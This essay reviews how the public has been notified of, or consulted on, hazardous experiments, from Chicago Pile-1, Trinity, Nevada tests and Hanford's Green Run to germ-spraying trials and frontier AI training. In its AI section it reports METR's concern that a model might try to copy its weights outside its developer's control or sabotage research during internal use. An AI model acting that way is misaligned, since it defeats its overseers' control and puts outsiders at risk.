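# Notification and Consent of the Public for Hazardous Experiments, from the First Reactors to Frontier AI Training

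## What it means to notify people of an experiment or ask their consent

Some experiments endanger people who have no part in them. A test reactor can release radiation over a town, an infected technician can carry a virus out of a laboratory, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system under test can break into someone else's computer. Since the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in 1942, some governments and research institutions have hidden such work from the people it might endanger, others have announced it or held hearings, and a few have let residents vote. Disputes about what researchers owe these people involve both notification and consent. *Notification* means telling people or authorities about an experiment that is planned, under way or has gone wrong, without giving them power over it. *Consent* means that the experiment may go ahead only if individuals, or a body acting for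 them, agree to it.

A research subject, such as a patient in a drug trial, reads a description of the risks, signs a form and can drop out later. Someone who lives across the street from a laboratory that grows dangerous viruses is not asked to sign anything, and may never learn what the building contains. This neighbour is a *bystander*, a person who bears some of an experiment's risk but is neither a researcher nor a subject. The neighbour bears an *imposed risk*, a chance of harm that one party's choice places on others.

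### Why consent stops at the research subject

The modern rules of informed consent grew out of crimes by doctors who experimented on people. Judges at Nuremberg wrote *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947, after trying physicians who had used concentration camp prisoners as subjects. It begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." *The Belmont Report* (1979), by a US national commission, later derived consent from respect for persons and held that valid consent requires information, comprehension and freedom from pressure. The abuses the commission had in mind ranged from the camps to the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis. In all of them, the victims were the people under study. The report noted that research can also harm a subject's family or society at large, but it left reviewers to weigh those harms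 against the benefits, without giving the family or society a say.

The Common Rule, the main US federal regulation on research with people, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information or biological samples through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses. The protection therefore depends on whether investigators collect or use someone's data or samples, not on whether the experiment endangers that person. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), a summary of a government workshop published by the US Office for Human Research Protections, describes cases outside this definition, including a study of recycled water in a university dormitory. Students who live in the test rooms consent, receive compensation and are warned not to drink the water, but a visiting friend is neither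 asked for consent nor warned. Federal rules specifically address one kind of third party, the fetus of a pregnant participant. A reactor test or an AI training run usually has no human subjects under the definition, so the consent rules don't apply.

History explains only part of the omission. Asking every bystander for consent would also be unworkable, as Steel explains in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026). Researchers can leave a patient who refuses out of a trial, but they would have to stop the experiment to respect a neighbour's refusal, so requiring each person's consent would give everyone nearby a veto. Nearly all research affects outsiders somehow, even if it only makes parking harder. Drivers also put each pedestrian they pass at a tiny risk of death without asking for consent. Steel concludes that the right to decide belongs to the community as a whole, and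 that in a democracy researchers already have its permission when they obey the law.

That answer carries most weight where lawmakers have actually considered the hazard. On Steel's own account, current US standards set no specific limit on the risks that research may impose on nonparticipants and require no consent from them. Compliance with rules that barely mention a risk is thin evidence that anyone agreed to it. (Philosophers disagree, too, about whether a vote can ever stand in for personal agreement when the possible harm is very large.)

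If nobody asks bystanders for their consent, someone else has to decide how much risk they may bear. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health sought expert advice on whether to fund a study that would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. The volunteers might pass the virus to sexual partners, fetuses or others in the community, and nobody knew how long they would stay infectious. The experts reasoned that the risk to bystanders should be close to zero, because bystanders might have no chance to learn of it, guard against it or refuse it. They advised against the study because it could not meet that standard. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues discussed the case in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (*Science*, 2018) and wrote that much existing regulation and ethics oversight addresses bystander risk poorly.

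The near-zero standard has critics, including Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist who helped to set it. She pointed out at the OHRP workshop that it protects bystanders more strictly than the rules protect patients whom researchers enrol without consent under a legal waiver. Those patients may be exposed to "minimal" risk, roughly the risk of daily life. Negligence law is looser still, since it lets people impose risks on strangers as long as they behave reasonably. The choice between these standards depends on whether research risks should be treated differently from other risks, which Fernandez Lynch left open.

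Notifying people has value even when they cannot refuse. Seema Shah, a lawyer and ethicist who also advised on the Zika study, told the same workshop that people who don't know about a risk cannot take precautions against it. Notice matters most when the risk is unusual. For example, residents of a city where Zika does not circulate have no reason to protect themselves from it unless somebody tells them.

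### From secrecy to a veto

Public involvement ranges from complete ignorance to a power to refuse, with several degrees between. The lowest is *secrecy*. In 1979 an anthrax accident at a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, killed 66 people. The authorities covered it up, and confirmation took 15 years (Resnik, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, 2024).

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires *notice after the fact*. A state that has had a serious nuclear accident must "forthwith notify" the states that it may affect. *Advance notice* reaches people before the work starts but leaves the decision with whoever already had it. In one example from the OHRP workshop, researchers planning to film the dining rooms of assisted-living homes to study residents with dementia would obtain a waiver of consent and notify the families.

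*Consultation* means inviting views that the decision-maker must hear but need not follow. US rules for emergency medicine trials, in which unconscious patients cannot consent, require researchers to consult the surrounding community. Steel notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects researchers to consider what they hear but does not require them to follow it. The Department of Homeland Security held public meetings before it built a high-containment animal disease laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, where many residents feared that an accident would devastate livestock. The laboratory opened in 2023. Resnik finds it unclear whether the objections did more than delay it.

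The highest level of public involvement is *consent*, or its negative form, a *veto*. In 2016 residents of Key Haven, Florida, voted against a trial release of genetically modified mosquitoes in their neighbourhood, and the company and the local mosquito control district moved the trial elsewhere.

Planners have used a similar scale for decades. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) classed informing and consultation as "tokenism" because citizens who are only informed or consulted "lack the power to insure that their views will be heeded". That criticism is fair when residents want to change a decision, but too harsh when what they need is a warning, since a family that learns of a leak in time can leave even if it had no say in the decision.

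### Who hears, and when

"The public knew" can mean many things, so four questions help in comparing experiments. Whom did the experimenters or the authorities tell? When did they tell them? What could those people do about it? What changed as a result?

Notice might go to a regulator, local officials, the neighbours, the general public or other states. Telling one group is no substitute for telling another, because each can respond differently. A regulator can often withhold a permit. Neighbours can take precautions, organise or sue. A foreign government can test its milk and warn its own citizens, though the nuclear convention doesn't require anyone to tell those citizens directly. In the Kansas case, the state's politicians wanted the laboratory for its jobs, while many people in Manhattan did not want it at all. The residents' opposition did not move the project, although the department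 had earlier dropped its first choice of site, Plum Island in New York, after a senator and a congressman opposed it.

The timing of notification matters as much. Notifying people before an experiment can lead to changes in the plan or stop it, and notifying them during it can still let them protect themselves. Notifying them afterwards helps mainly with treatment, compensation and preventing the next accident. An announcement may also come before the work starts but after every real decision has been made. Arnstein observed, in a passage reproduced in CBM's *The ladder of citizen participation*, that people who receive information late in the planning have little chance to influence the result. Resnik similarly complains that by the time a study reaches a US research institution's biosafety committee, which includes outside members, others have already decided whether to fund dangerous research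 of that kind.

The Key Haven case shows how the four answers fit together. Federal agencies reviewed the mosquito company's application, and between 2012 and 2014, well before any release, the mosquito control district polled residents and held public meetings. Residents could comment, petition and finally vote. As a result, the location changed, and in 2021 the company won permission for trials on other islands in the Florida Keys. Resnik cites critics who still doubt that the process was fair. Three federal agencies took turns claiming authority over the mosquitoes, and it is unclear what the FDA did with the 2,649 comments it received.

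### How far a hazard can reach

Key Haven voted against the trials, but voters in Monroe County, which contains Key Haven, approved them around the same time. Whether "the community" agreed depended on which boundary one used, and that boundary should depend partly on how far the harm could spread.

How easily officials can notify everyone at risk depends on how far the hazard can spread. Anthrax can kill people downwind of a leak, as it did at Sverdlovsk, but it does not pass readily from person to person. The people at risk therefore live in a definite area, and an official could in principle knock on every door. A town meeting near the site would miss most of the people endangered by a hazard that spreads farther. The SARS virus escaped twice from a Beijing laboratory during the epidemic of 2003 and 2004, infecting nine people and killing one. Nuclear weapons tests in French Polynesia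 exposed nearly 125,000 residents to excessive radiation, according to a speaker at the OHRP workshop.

A few hazards could reach everyone. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made this point about laboratory-made influenza strains that might pass easily between people. They used a rate of two laboratory infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, drawn from US facilities one level below maximum containment. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. One estimate they cite gives each infection at least a 10% chance of spreading widely, so the decade's work would carry a roughly 2% risk of starting an extensive outbreak. These inputs are rough, and Lipsitch and Galvani wanted a rigorous assessment before any more such experiments went ahead.

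Their argument extends part of the Nuremberg Code to the public. They keep the requirements that an experiment's importance must justify its risk and that no safer method would yield the same benefit. They leave out the requirement of consent, which no electorate could give on behalf of everyone a pandemic could reach. Instead, they ask for an international discussion that people with a stake in the research do not dominate, which is consultation on the scale above.

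### Training runs and dangerous-capability tests

AI development raises the same questions in a less familiar setting. The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it responds. Developers set the weights by *training*, in which computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model performs well. A *frontier training run* trains a model at or near the largest scale or highest capability yet reached, and can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Engineers measure its size by the number of arithmetic steps involved, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and under some recent laws that number determines which developers must report to the authorities.

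A *dangerous-capability test* evaluates whether a model can do serious harm, such as hacking into a network or helping someone make a weapon. Testers often reduce the safeguards that make the public version refuse such requests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They may also give the model software tools and a simulated company network to attack if they are testing its hacking ability. People outside the laboratory then depend on *containment*, the physical or digital barriers meant to keep an experiment's hazard inside. Containment for a virus includes sealed rooms and filtered air, while for a model it consists mostly of restrictions on which computers the model can reach.

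People outside the company could come to harm during a model's training, testing, internal use or release. The most obvious danger comes at release, when millions of users gain access and some of them misuse the model. Developers' safety policies have concentrated on checks before release, much as a carmaker runs crash tests before it sells a car. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that the comparison fails, because a car in the factory threatens few people outside it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that even during training a model may pursue goals its developers never intended, for instance by trying to copy its weights to computers outside the company's control. Once training ends, thieves could steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them, even if it withdraws the product from sale. During internal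 use, employees might turn the model to their own ends, or the model might sabotage the research it is helping with. A hacking test with weak containment leaves a model capable of attacks, with its safeguards lowered, one barrier away from other people's computers.

In January 2025, METR described these harms to outsiders as possibilities and offered no case in which a model had caused them, but its objection to secrecy does not depend on one. METR wrote that a company that develops a powerful model in secret and announces it only on release puts people at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". It wanted companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for handling them, and wanted the public to know enough to "give input or prepare". This amounts to notification with some consultation rather than consent, because the company still decides whether to train the model.

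The neighbours of an AI experiment are also harder to identify. People who live beside a data centre may worry about its noise or its demand for electricity, but a model that escapes a hacking test threatens whoever owns the systems it can reach, perhaps on another continent. A reactor's operator can write to every address within a set distance, whereas an AI developer may not know whom to warn until the model has already reached their systems.

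## Experiments kept secret from the people nearby, 1942 to 1969

Arthur Compton, the physicist who led the American effort to build a nuclear reactor, planned to start the first one in the Argonne Forest, about 25 miles southwest of Chicago. In late October 1942 construction workers there went on strike, and the site could not be ready before the end of the year. Enrico Fermi, who was designing the reactor, suggested using a squash court in the middle of the city instead, under the stands of Stagg Field, an abandoned football ground on the University of Chicago campus. Both men worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme to build an atomic bomb, and feared that German scientists would build one first. Compton later wrote that the project had become "more vital than life or death" to them, in a passage reproduced in the University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain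 reaction*.

### The reactor under the football stands

Chicago Pile-1 was a 20-foot heap of graphite bricks containing lumps of uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, which release more neutrons. The danger was that this chain reaction would grow too fast to stop. Fermi calculated that the pile's power would take some minutes to double, which left ample time to push in control rods coated with cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. The growth is slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds after the atom splits, and a reaction that depends on them cannot speed up suddenly. Compton checked and accepted the calculation.

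The builders backed up their calculations with physical safeguards. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the pile had three sets of control rods. One set worked automatically, and George Weil moved another by hand, a foot or less at a time, while Fermi compared each reading with his prediction. The last was an emergency rod hanging from a rope, which a physicist stood ready to cut with an axe. Three more men waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution if the rods jammed. On the morning of 2 December 1942, the automatic rod slammed in because someone had set its safety threshold too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. That afternoon the reaction sustained itself for 28 minutes before he shut it down.

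Robert Rosner, a physicist at the university, puts the pile's maximum output at 2 watts, about as much as a night light. He told WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project's Work In Chicago?* that the public was in no real danger, but he doubts that the scientists fully understood this at the time and thinks "they were probably taking a chance". His figure fits the first day, but ten days later the operators ran the pile at about 200 watts. It had no radiation shield, and they returned to low power because of the radiation nearby.

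Accounts differ on who approved the move into the city. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Compton informed neither General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, nor the S-1 Executive Committee, the scientists who supervised bomb research for the government. The committee discovered in November that he was already building at Stagg Field, and Groves and a group of scientists then took several days to satisfy themselves that the experiment posed little danger. In a memoir passage reproduced by the blog Isegoria, however, Groves describes discussing the idea with Compton and having "serious misgivings", since nobody knew how far the danger would extend if the pile exploded. He did not interfere. In both versions, the only people who weighed the risk to Chicago wanted the reactor to work.

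Compton also decided not to tell Robert Maynard Hutchins, the university's president. He admitted that protocol required it, but he reasoned that Hutchins, a lawyer, could not judge the hazard for himself and would have had to refuse to protect the university's interests. Compton thought that would have been the wrong answer. Historians still debate how much Hutchins knew, according to a University of Chicago history reviewed in December 2025. Rosner suspects that he had a vague notion and that people kept it vague on purpose. The university history states without qualification that nobody notified the mayor or other elected officials. WBEZ reached the same conclusion about the mayor, Edward Kelly, relying on Rosner, other experts and memoirs of the period.

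The secrecy lasted as long as the war. In April 1945, the student newspaper mentioned Compton's work on atomic energy in half a line, and the military collected every copy on campus overnight and destroyed the printing plates.

### Trinity

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in the desert of southern New Mexico, in a test code-named Trinity. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, had asked in 1942 whether a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe examined the idea and judged that it could not happen.

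The calculation compares two rates. Heated air gains energy as nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses energy as its electrons give off radiation. The burning can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, more than a year after the test. They found that the losses always outweighed the gains, even on assumptions that favoured ignition, but they also wrote that the lack of a satisfactory experimental basis made further work highly desirable. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the odds of catastrophe had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe objected that no such probability had ever come out of the calculation. Physicists settled the matter among themselves, in secret, although the hazard, if real,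 threatened everyone. (Collider laboratories later had to answer a similar question in public.)

The army did prepare for fallout, a more ordinary danger. About 160 soldiers waited north of the site with vehicles, ready to evacuate ranches and towns, but the residents knew nothing of these plans. People saw the flash across several states, and afterward the commander of the Alamogordo air base announced that a remote ammunition magazine had exploded. He added that gas shells in the magazine might force the army to move a few civilians from their homes temporarily. This would have explained an evacuation without mentioning radiation, but the army evacuated nobody.

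Ash fell on ranches where families collected drinking water from their roofs and milked their own cows. In 2010 a project for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that radiation in some public areas after the test had reached about 10,000 times the level now allowed, and that earlier assessments had left out the radioactive material people swallowed or inhaled. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid, but the estimate is very uncertain because few measurements of food and water survive. Such a study cannot establish what caused any one patient's tumour. News From The States reported in 2025 that Tina Cordova, who has had cancer and co-founded a group for people downwind of Trinity, counts five generations of cancer in her family. Family histories like hers led residents to demand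 an inquiry, but they can't show whether fallout, inheritance or chance caused the cancers.

### Notices without dates in Nevada

The government could not hide the tests it began in Nevada in January 1951, because people in Las Vegas could see the flashes. So the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme in 1947, put up handbills around the test site announcing that it would explode atomic bombs there but would not publicise the time of any test. It assured readers that it expected no danger outside the range.

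This gave residents partial advance notice. They knew what was happening and roughly where, but not when to stay indoors, and they had been falsely assured about the risk. In May 1953 a test later nicknamed "Dirty Harry" dropped heavy fallout on St. George, Utah. Officials asked people there to stay inside for a few hours, but only after the cloud had arrived. In a 1957 booklet, the AEC advised the site's neighbours that their best action was "not to be worried about fall-out".

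After fallout fogged film at Eastman Kodak's factory in Rochester, New York, and the company complained, the AEC agreed to give film manufacturers advance information about tests and where the fallout might go. The agency was therefore able to issue forecasts, but it sent none to dairy farmers or parents, even though iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid, reached children mainly through milk. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers in the United States. The range is wide partly because nobody had recorded what people ate and drank.

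### Releases on purpose

Most of what is known about the secret radiation releases comes from the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up to investigate Cold War experiments. Its best-known case was the Green Run at Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington state. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the US Air Force wanted to find and measure Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off, so it needed a strong source of these gases to practise on.

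Plutonium factories dissolve used reactor fuel in acid, which releases radioactive iodine. Hanford's operators normally let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days first, because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days. They also ran the exhaust through scrubbers that removed an estimated 90% of the iodine. For the Green Run, on 3 December 1949, they dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and left the scrubbers off. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the stack. (One curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second.) The weather was unsuitable for the experiment, but the Hanford scientist in charge of the decision went ahead anyway, and the plume stayed over the area for days. Contamination on vegetation reached 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock over the long term.

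Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repetition. No one yet knew that milk was the main route by which iodine reached people. Mark Goodman, who researched the releases for ACHRE's staff, points out that winter was all that kept dairy cows off the contaminated pasture, so the harm was low largely by luck. He found no record that anyone had weighed the risks against the benefits, and no lasting gain to American intelligence.

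In the RaLa tests, scientists at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, set off nearly 250 explosions containing radioactive lanthanum between 1944 and the early 1960s to check whether bomb components collapsed evenly. After studying the fallout in 1949 and 1950, the laboratory set off the explosions only when the wind blew away from its own town. The wind usually carried the clouds north and east, over sparsely populated country where most of the communities were Pueblo or Spanish-speaking. A local activist told ACHRE that this showed "callous disregard" for them. ACHRE concluded that exposures there were probably more frequent than in Los Alamos but smaller. The laboratory made no concerted effort to tell the Pueblo people about the tests until 1994.

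The army had meanwhile been testing radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust instead of exploding, at its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. ACHRE's estimates put these programmes beside Hanford's routine production, which released far more than the Green Run:

| Activity | Amount released | Expected cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford production, 1945–1947 | 700,000 curies of iodine-131 | About 1.6 thyroid cancers in a group of 3,200 |
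| RaLa tests, 1944–1962 | 250,000 curies of lanthanum-140 | 0.4 among 10,000 people |
| Green Run, 1949 | 8,000 curies of iodine-131 | 0.04 among 30,000 people |
| Dugway weapon tests, 1949–1952 | 13,000 curies of tantalum-182 | Unknown |

These figures come from models because a study of sick people could not detect a fraction of one case. Researchers in Seattle examined more than 3,000 people who had lived near Hanford as children, and in 2002 they reported no link between estimated iodine dose and thyroid disease. This result makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

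The military also released bacteria and chemicals over cities. For about a week in September 1950, a navy ship off San Francisco sprayed *Serratia marcescens* and a *Bacillus* species to learn how vulnerable a coastal city was to germ warfare. The army considered both harmless, and *Serratia* forms red colonies that are easy to trace. Its monitoring suggested that nearly all of the city's 800,000 residents had inhaled 5,000 or more particles. A few weeks later, doctors at a San Francisco hospital treated 11 patients with *Serratia* infections, which they found unusual enough to publish, and one of the patients, Edward Nevin, died. Whether the test caused the infections is still unknown. The timing strongly suggests a link, but the patients had all undergone medical procedures at the same hospital and other hospitals reported no such cluster, which suggests that the infection may have spread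 inside the building. The doctors who might have investigated at the time did not know about the test.

In 1953–54 and again in the 1960s, the army sprayed zinc cadmium sulfide, a fluorescent powder, in St. Louis to study how a cloud of germs would drift. It sprayed mainly in crowded, poor districts where many residents were Black. As a cover story, the army told city officials that it was testing smoke screens to hide the city from enemy bombers, so they could agree to the spraying without knowing its purpose. Cadmium can cause lung cancer and kidney damage. In 1997 the National Research Council judged that the doses were too low to expect harm, even if all the cadmium had been in a toxic form. But it found little research on the effects of inhaling the compound, and asked the army to sponsor more.

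### Whether the war explains the silence

The case for keeping the reactor secret from its neighbours in 1942 is strong, because a public warning would have revealed to Germany that American physicists were close to a chain reaction. But Hutchins could have kept the secret as well as the graduate students on the project did. Compton didn't tell him because he expected him to refuse. The remaining justification is urgency. The pile ran on 2 December and the Argonne site was due around the end of that month, so building in the city saved about a month. Someone who shared Compton's fear of a German bomb might well have made the same choice, but Compton was risking other people's safety.

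Military secrecy can justify the lack of a public warning about Trinity for only the first three weeks. Japan was still fighting in July 1945, and the bomb's existence was a real military secret until President Truman announced it on 6 August. About a sixth of the iodine-131 was left by then, along with longer-lived material in soil and cisterns, so even a late warning could have helped, but none came. Hanford's wartime managers similarly refused to let their contractor hold a practice evacuation because Groves thought it would wreck the project's security.

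A safety panel that the AEC set up in 1947 concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate", and Hanford cut its daily iodine emissions by a factor of 1,000. The Green Run of 1949 broke with that policy. Its defenders can argue that the Cold War was dangerous and that the Soviet Union would have disguised its plants if it had learned how the Air Force meant to find them. ACHRE accepted this as a reason to hide the purpose, but it distinguished secrecy about the reason for a risk, or its source, from secrecy about whether the risk exists. Nevada residents, for example, knew about the bomb tests while the bomb designs stayed secret. The committee could not say whether Hanford could have issued a similar notice without revealing the secret purpose. Even with a notice, officials could not have told parents to avoid milk, because they did not yet know that milk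 was a source of exposure.

At Dugway, officials mostly feared the public's reaction. A briefing for Truman called the risk of the weapon tests negligible but warned of an "adverse public reaction" if people learned of them too early. Joseph Hamilton, the physician who chaired the tests' safety panel and strongly supported the programme, worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would stumble on the site, and proposed a low-key announcement. His superiors refused, and refused again when the army's Chemical Corps made the same request. Goodman sees no sign of a security motive. ACHRE was more cautious, because the documents recording the final decisions are missing and officials may have treated public alarm as a security problem in itself.

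That reasoning would justify hiding almost anything unpopular. In 1949 a government committee under James Conant, the president of Harvard, considered how much to tell Americans about atomic and other unconventional weapons. A majority opposed saying more about atomic weapons, partly because they saw no public demand for the information, though people can hardly ask about a programme they don't know exists.

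Secrecy at Hanford continued in peacetime. In 1946, to measure iodine in local livestock, security agents introduced one of the site's biologists to farmers as an expert from the Department of Agriculture. He held a detector to the animals' throats while the owners looked elsewhere. In 1954 Parker warned that contamination might require closing parts of the Columbia River to fishing. Hanford issued no warning about the fish until many years later, partly to keep plutonium output figures secret and partly for public relations.

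### How the secrets came out

These programmes became public through reporters, activists and congressional inquiries rather than scheduled disclosure. Reporters revealed the San Francisco spraying in 1976, and Edward Nevin's grandson first learned of it from a newspaper. At Senate hearings the next year, the army acknowledged 239 open-air germ warfare tests between 1949 and 1969. In February 1986 the Department of Energy gave activists 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years, and readers noticed puzzling references to a "Green Run". Senator John Glenn then asked Congress's investigators to look for similar events. They reported twelve more in 1993, and further searches raised the total to several hundred, according to ACHRE.

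ACHRE concluded that the health risks from the intentional releases had probably been negligible and that secrecy had done greater damage. Secrecy had denied people the chance to protect themselves, for instance by staying indoors or changing what they ate, and had destroyed the government's credibility as a source of reassurance. Tom Bailie, a farmer near Hanford, told the committee that every family along one stretch of road, which he called a "death mile," had thyroid trouble, cancer or disabled children. The committee doubted that even a sound federally funded study could now convince people like him otherwise. Distrust is harder to measure than a radiation dose, and witnesses who travel to a hearing are not a random sample of residents. Still, the same distrust appeared at Hanford, at Los Alamos and in an Alaskan village where the release had been tiny.

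ACHRE gave a "qualified yes" when asked whether another Green Run could happen. Environmental law applied to secret programmes, but officials could invoke national security to limit public review. The committee wanted disclosure at the earliest safe date, records good enough for residents to check, and some substitute for public scrutiny while a project stayed classified.

### A duty to notify, and its repeal

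Congress began restricting open-air tests before any of this became public. A law of November 1969 barred spending on open-air tests of lethal chemical or biological warfare agents unless the government met certain conditions. These included a presidential determination and notice to Congress and state governors, according to the heading in the U.S. Code's *Transportation, open air testing, and disposal* (2021).

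In July 1977, four months after the Senate hearings on the germ tests, Congress barred the Defense Department from testing a chemical or biological agent on a civilian population unless it first notified local civilian officials and then waited 30 days (U.S. Code, 1996). San Francisco had received no such warning. The law did not give officials or residents a veto, and it did not require anyone to tell the residents.

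Congress repealed that duty in 1997 and replaced it with section 1520a of title 50, which leaves out local officials. The section is mainly a prohibition, though people sometimes describe it as a public-notice law. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of human subjects for testing of chemical or biological agents* (2019) forbids the Defense Department from testing such agents on civilian populations or human subjects, except for peaceful research, law enforcement and protection against chemical and biological weapons. Tests under an exception require informed consent from each human subject, and the department must report plans involving human subjects to two congressional committees, then wait 30 days.

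The consent requirement protects anyone who counts as a subject much better than the old law did, since nobody could collect consent forms from all of San Francisco. Bystanders are less well protected. The navy's spraying was meant to study defence against germ weapons, which is one of the exceptions, and the army did not consider the residents subjects. The statute also covers only micro-organisms and substances that can cause disease, damage materials or harm the environment, so a tester who sincerely believed a bacterium harmless, as the army did in 1950, might conclude that the law did not apply. A court could well disagree on both points, but under the 1977 rule local officials would at least have heard about a planned test of a covered agent in time to object.

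### Paying people who never had a warning

People who fell ill after the Nevada tests sued the government for failing to warn them. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah ruled for ten of 24 representative plaintiffs, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987. It held that officials who decide how much to warn the public are making policy, for which the government is immune from suit. The Nevin family lost for much the same reason. The courts therefore did not enforce a duty to warn. *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, the Justice Department's summary of the programme that followed, presents the 1990 Act as Congress's response to the dismissed lawsuits.

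The Act pays people who lived in certain places at certain times and later developed listed diseases. They do not have to prove that radiation made them ill, which would be impossible in most cases. For 35 years it left out the people downwind of Trinity, the first Americans exposed to a bomb test. The programme expired in June 2024. When Congress revived it in July 2025, it added the Trinity downwinders, as Axios reported, along with people who had lived near certain sites contaminated by Manhattan Project waste. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) gives 2028 as the end of the extension.

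The Justice Department (2026) announced on 17 November 2026 that it had awarded more than $1 billion under the renewed law. It had received over 67,000 claims since July 2025 and approved over 14,000, with payments ranging from $25,000 to $100,000. Some St. Louis residents qualify because of uranium waste, but exposure to the army's spraying there or to the Green Run does not entitle anyone to payment. Rep. Moylan's office (2026), which is promoting a bill to widen the programme again, objects that the programme still excludes exposed communities and requires complicated documentation. Many claimants must show where they were living during tests more than sixty years ago.

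## Power reactors and the public hearing, 1954 to 2026

Until 1954, the federal government owned every power reactor project in the country. That year Congress, fearing that the Soviet Union and Britain would get ahead in nuclear electricity, passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies build reactors. The Act told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had tested bombs in Nevada without announcing the dates, to encourage these companies, and also made it responsible for the safety of their reactors. The same five commissioners therefore had to promote the industry and reject its dangerous projects.

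A company needed the AEC's approval twice. The agency first reviewed a preliminary design and, if satisfied, issued a construction permit. When the plant was nearly finished, the agency reviewed the final design and decided whether to grant an operating licence, which allowed the owner to load fuel. This let engineers work out the details of a new technology as they built it, but the owner might spend tens of millions of dollars before anyone had to show that the plant was safe to run.

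### The advisers' letter about Fermi 1

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. They named it after Enrico Fermi, who had run the first reactor under the stands of a Chicago football field. Fermi 1 was to be a *fast breeder*, which uses fast-moving neutrons to turn a common form of uranium into plutonium, making at least as much fuel as it burns. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which carries heat away well but can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

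Almost nobody had experience with such machines. In November 1955 a small government breeder in Idaho partly melted during a deliberately risky experiment. An operator misunderstood a signal and used the slower of two shutdown methods, and the accident took about two seconds. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed Cisler's plan in June 1956. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the AEC's successor, the committee found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at the site without endangering the public. It doubted that the missing experiments could be finished before the company wanted to start up.

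Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the advisers' work on fast reactors, was about 95% confident that more research would settle the known questions about the design, although some colleagues put the figure as low as 50%. Brooks worried more about questions nobody had thought to ask. He wrote that new technologies always produce surprises, and that some are "matters of apparently trivial detail" that still affect safety. The best way to find them was to run a prototype first, and some advisers wanted one at a remote site.

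The company received a copy of the advisers' letter in mid-June. Congress learned of it almost by accident. On 28 June Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency had not yet decided whether to permit the reactor. The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read out the advisers' conclusions to support a request for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, about them.

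Anderson asked for the letter and described its contents to Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, who also asked for it. The AEC offered Anderson's committee a copy on condition that it stay confidential, and the committee sent it back. The AEC refused to give Williams the letter but offered him a meeting and the public parts of the application. Its officials argued that advisers would write less freely if outsiders could read their advice before a decision, and that a single letter would mislead people who had not followed the discussions. These are reasonable grounds for keeping a draft private, but they don't explain why the applicant was allowed to read the letter when the state wasn't.

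### The permit and the lawsuit

The AEC's staff agreed with the advisers about which problems remained, but thought the company and the AEC could solve them before the reactor ran. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he feared that waiting would delay an important programme. On 1 August 1956, three commissioners voted for a provisional permit and Murray voted against. He asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but the others refused. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August, in time for a groundbreaking that the company had scheduled more than a month before the advisers met to review its application.

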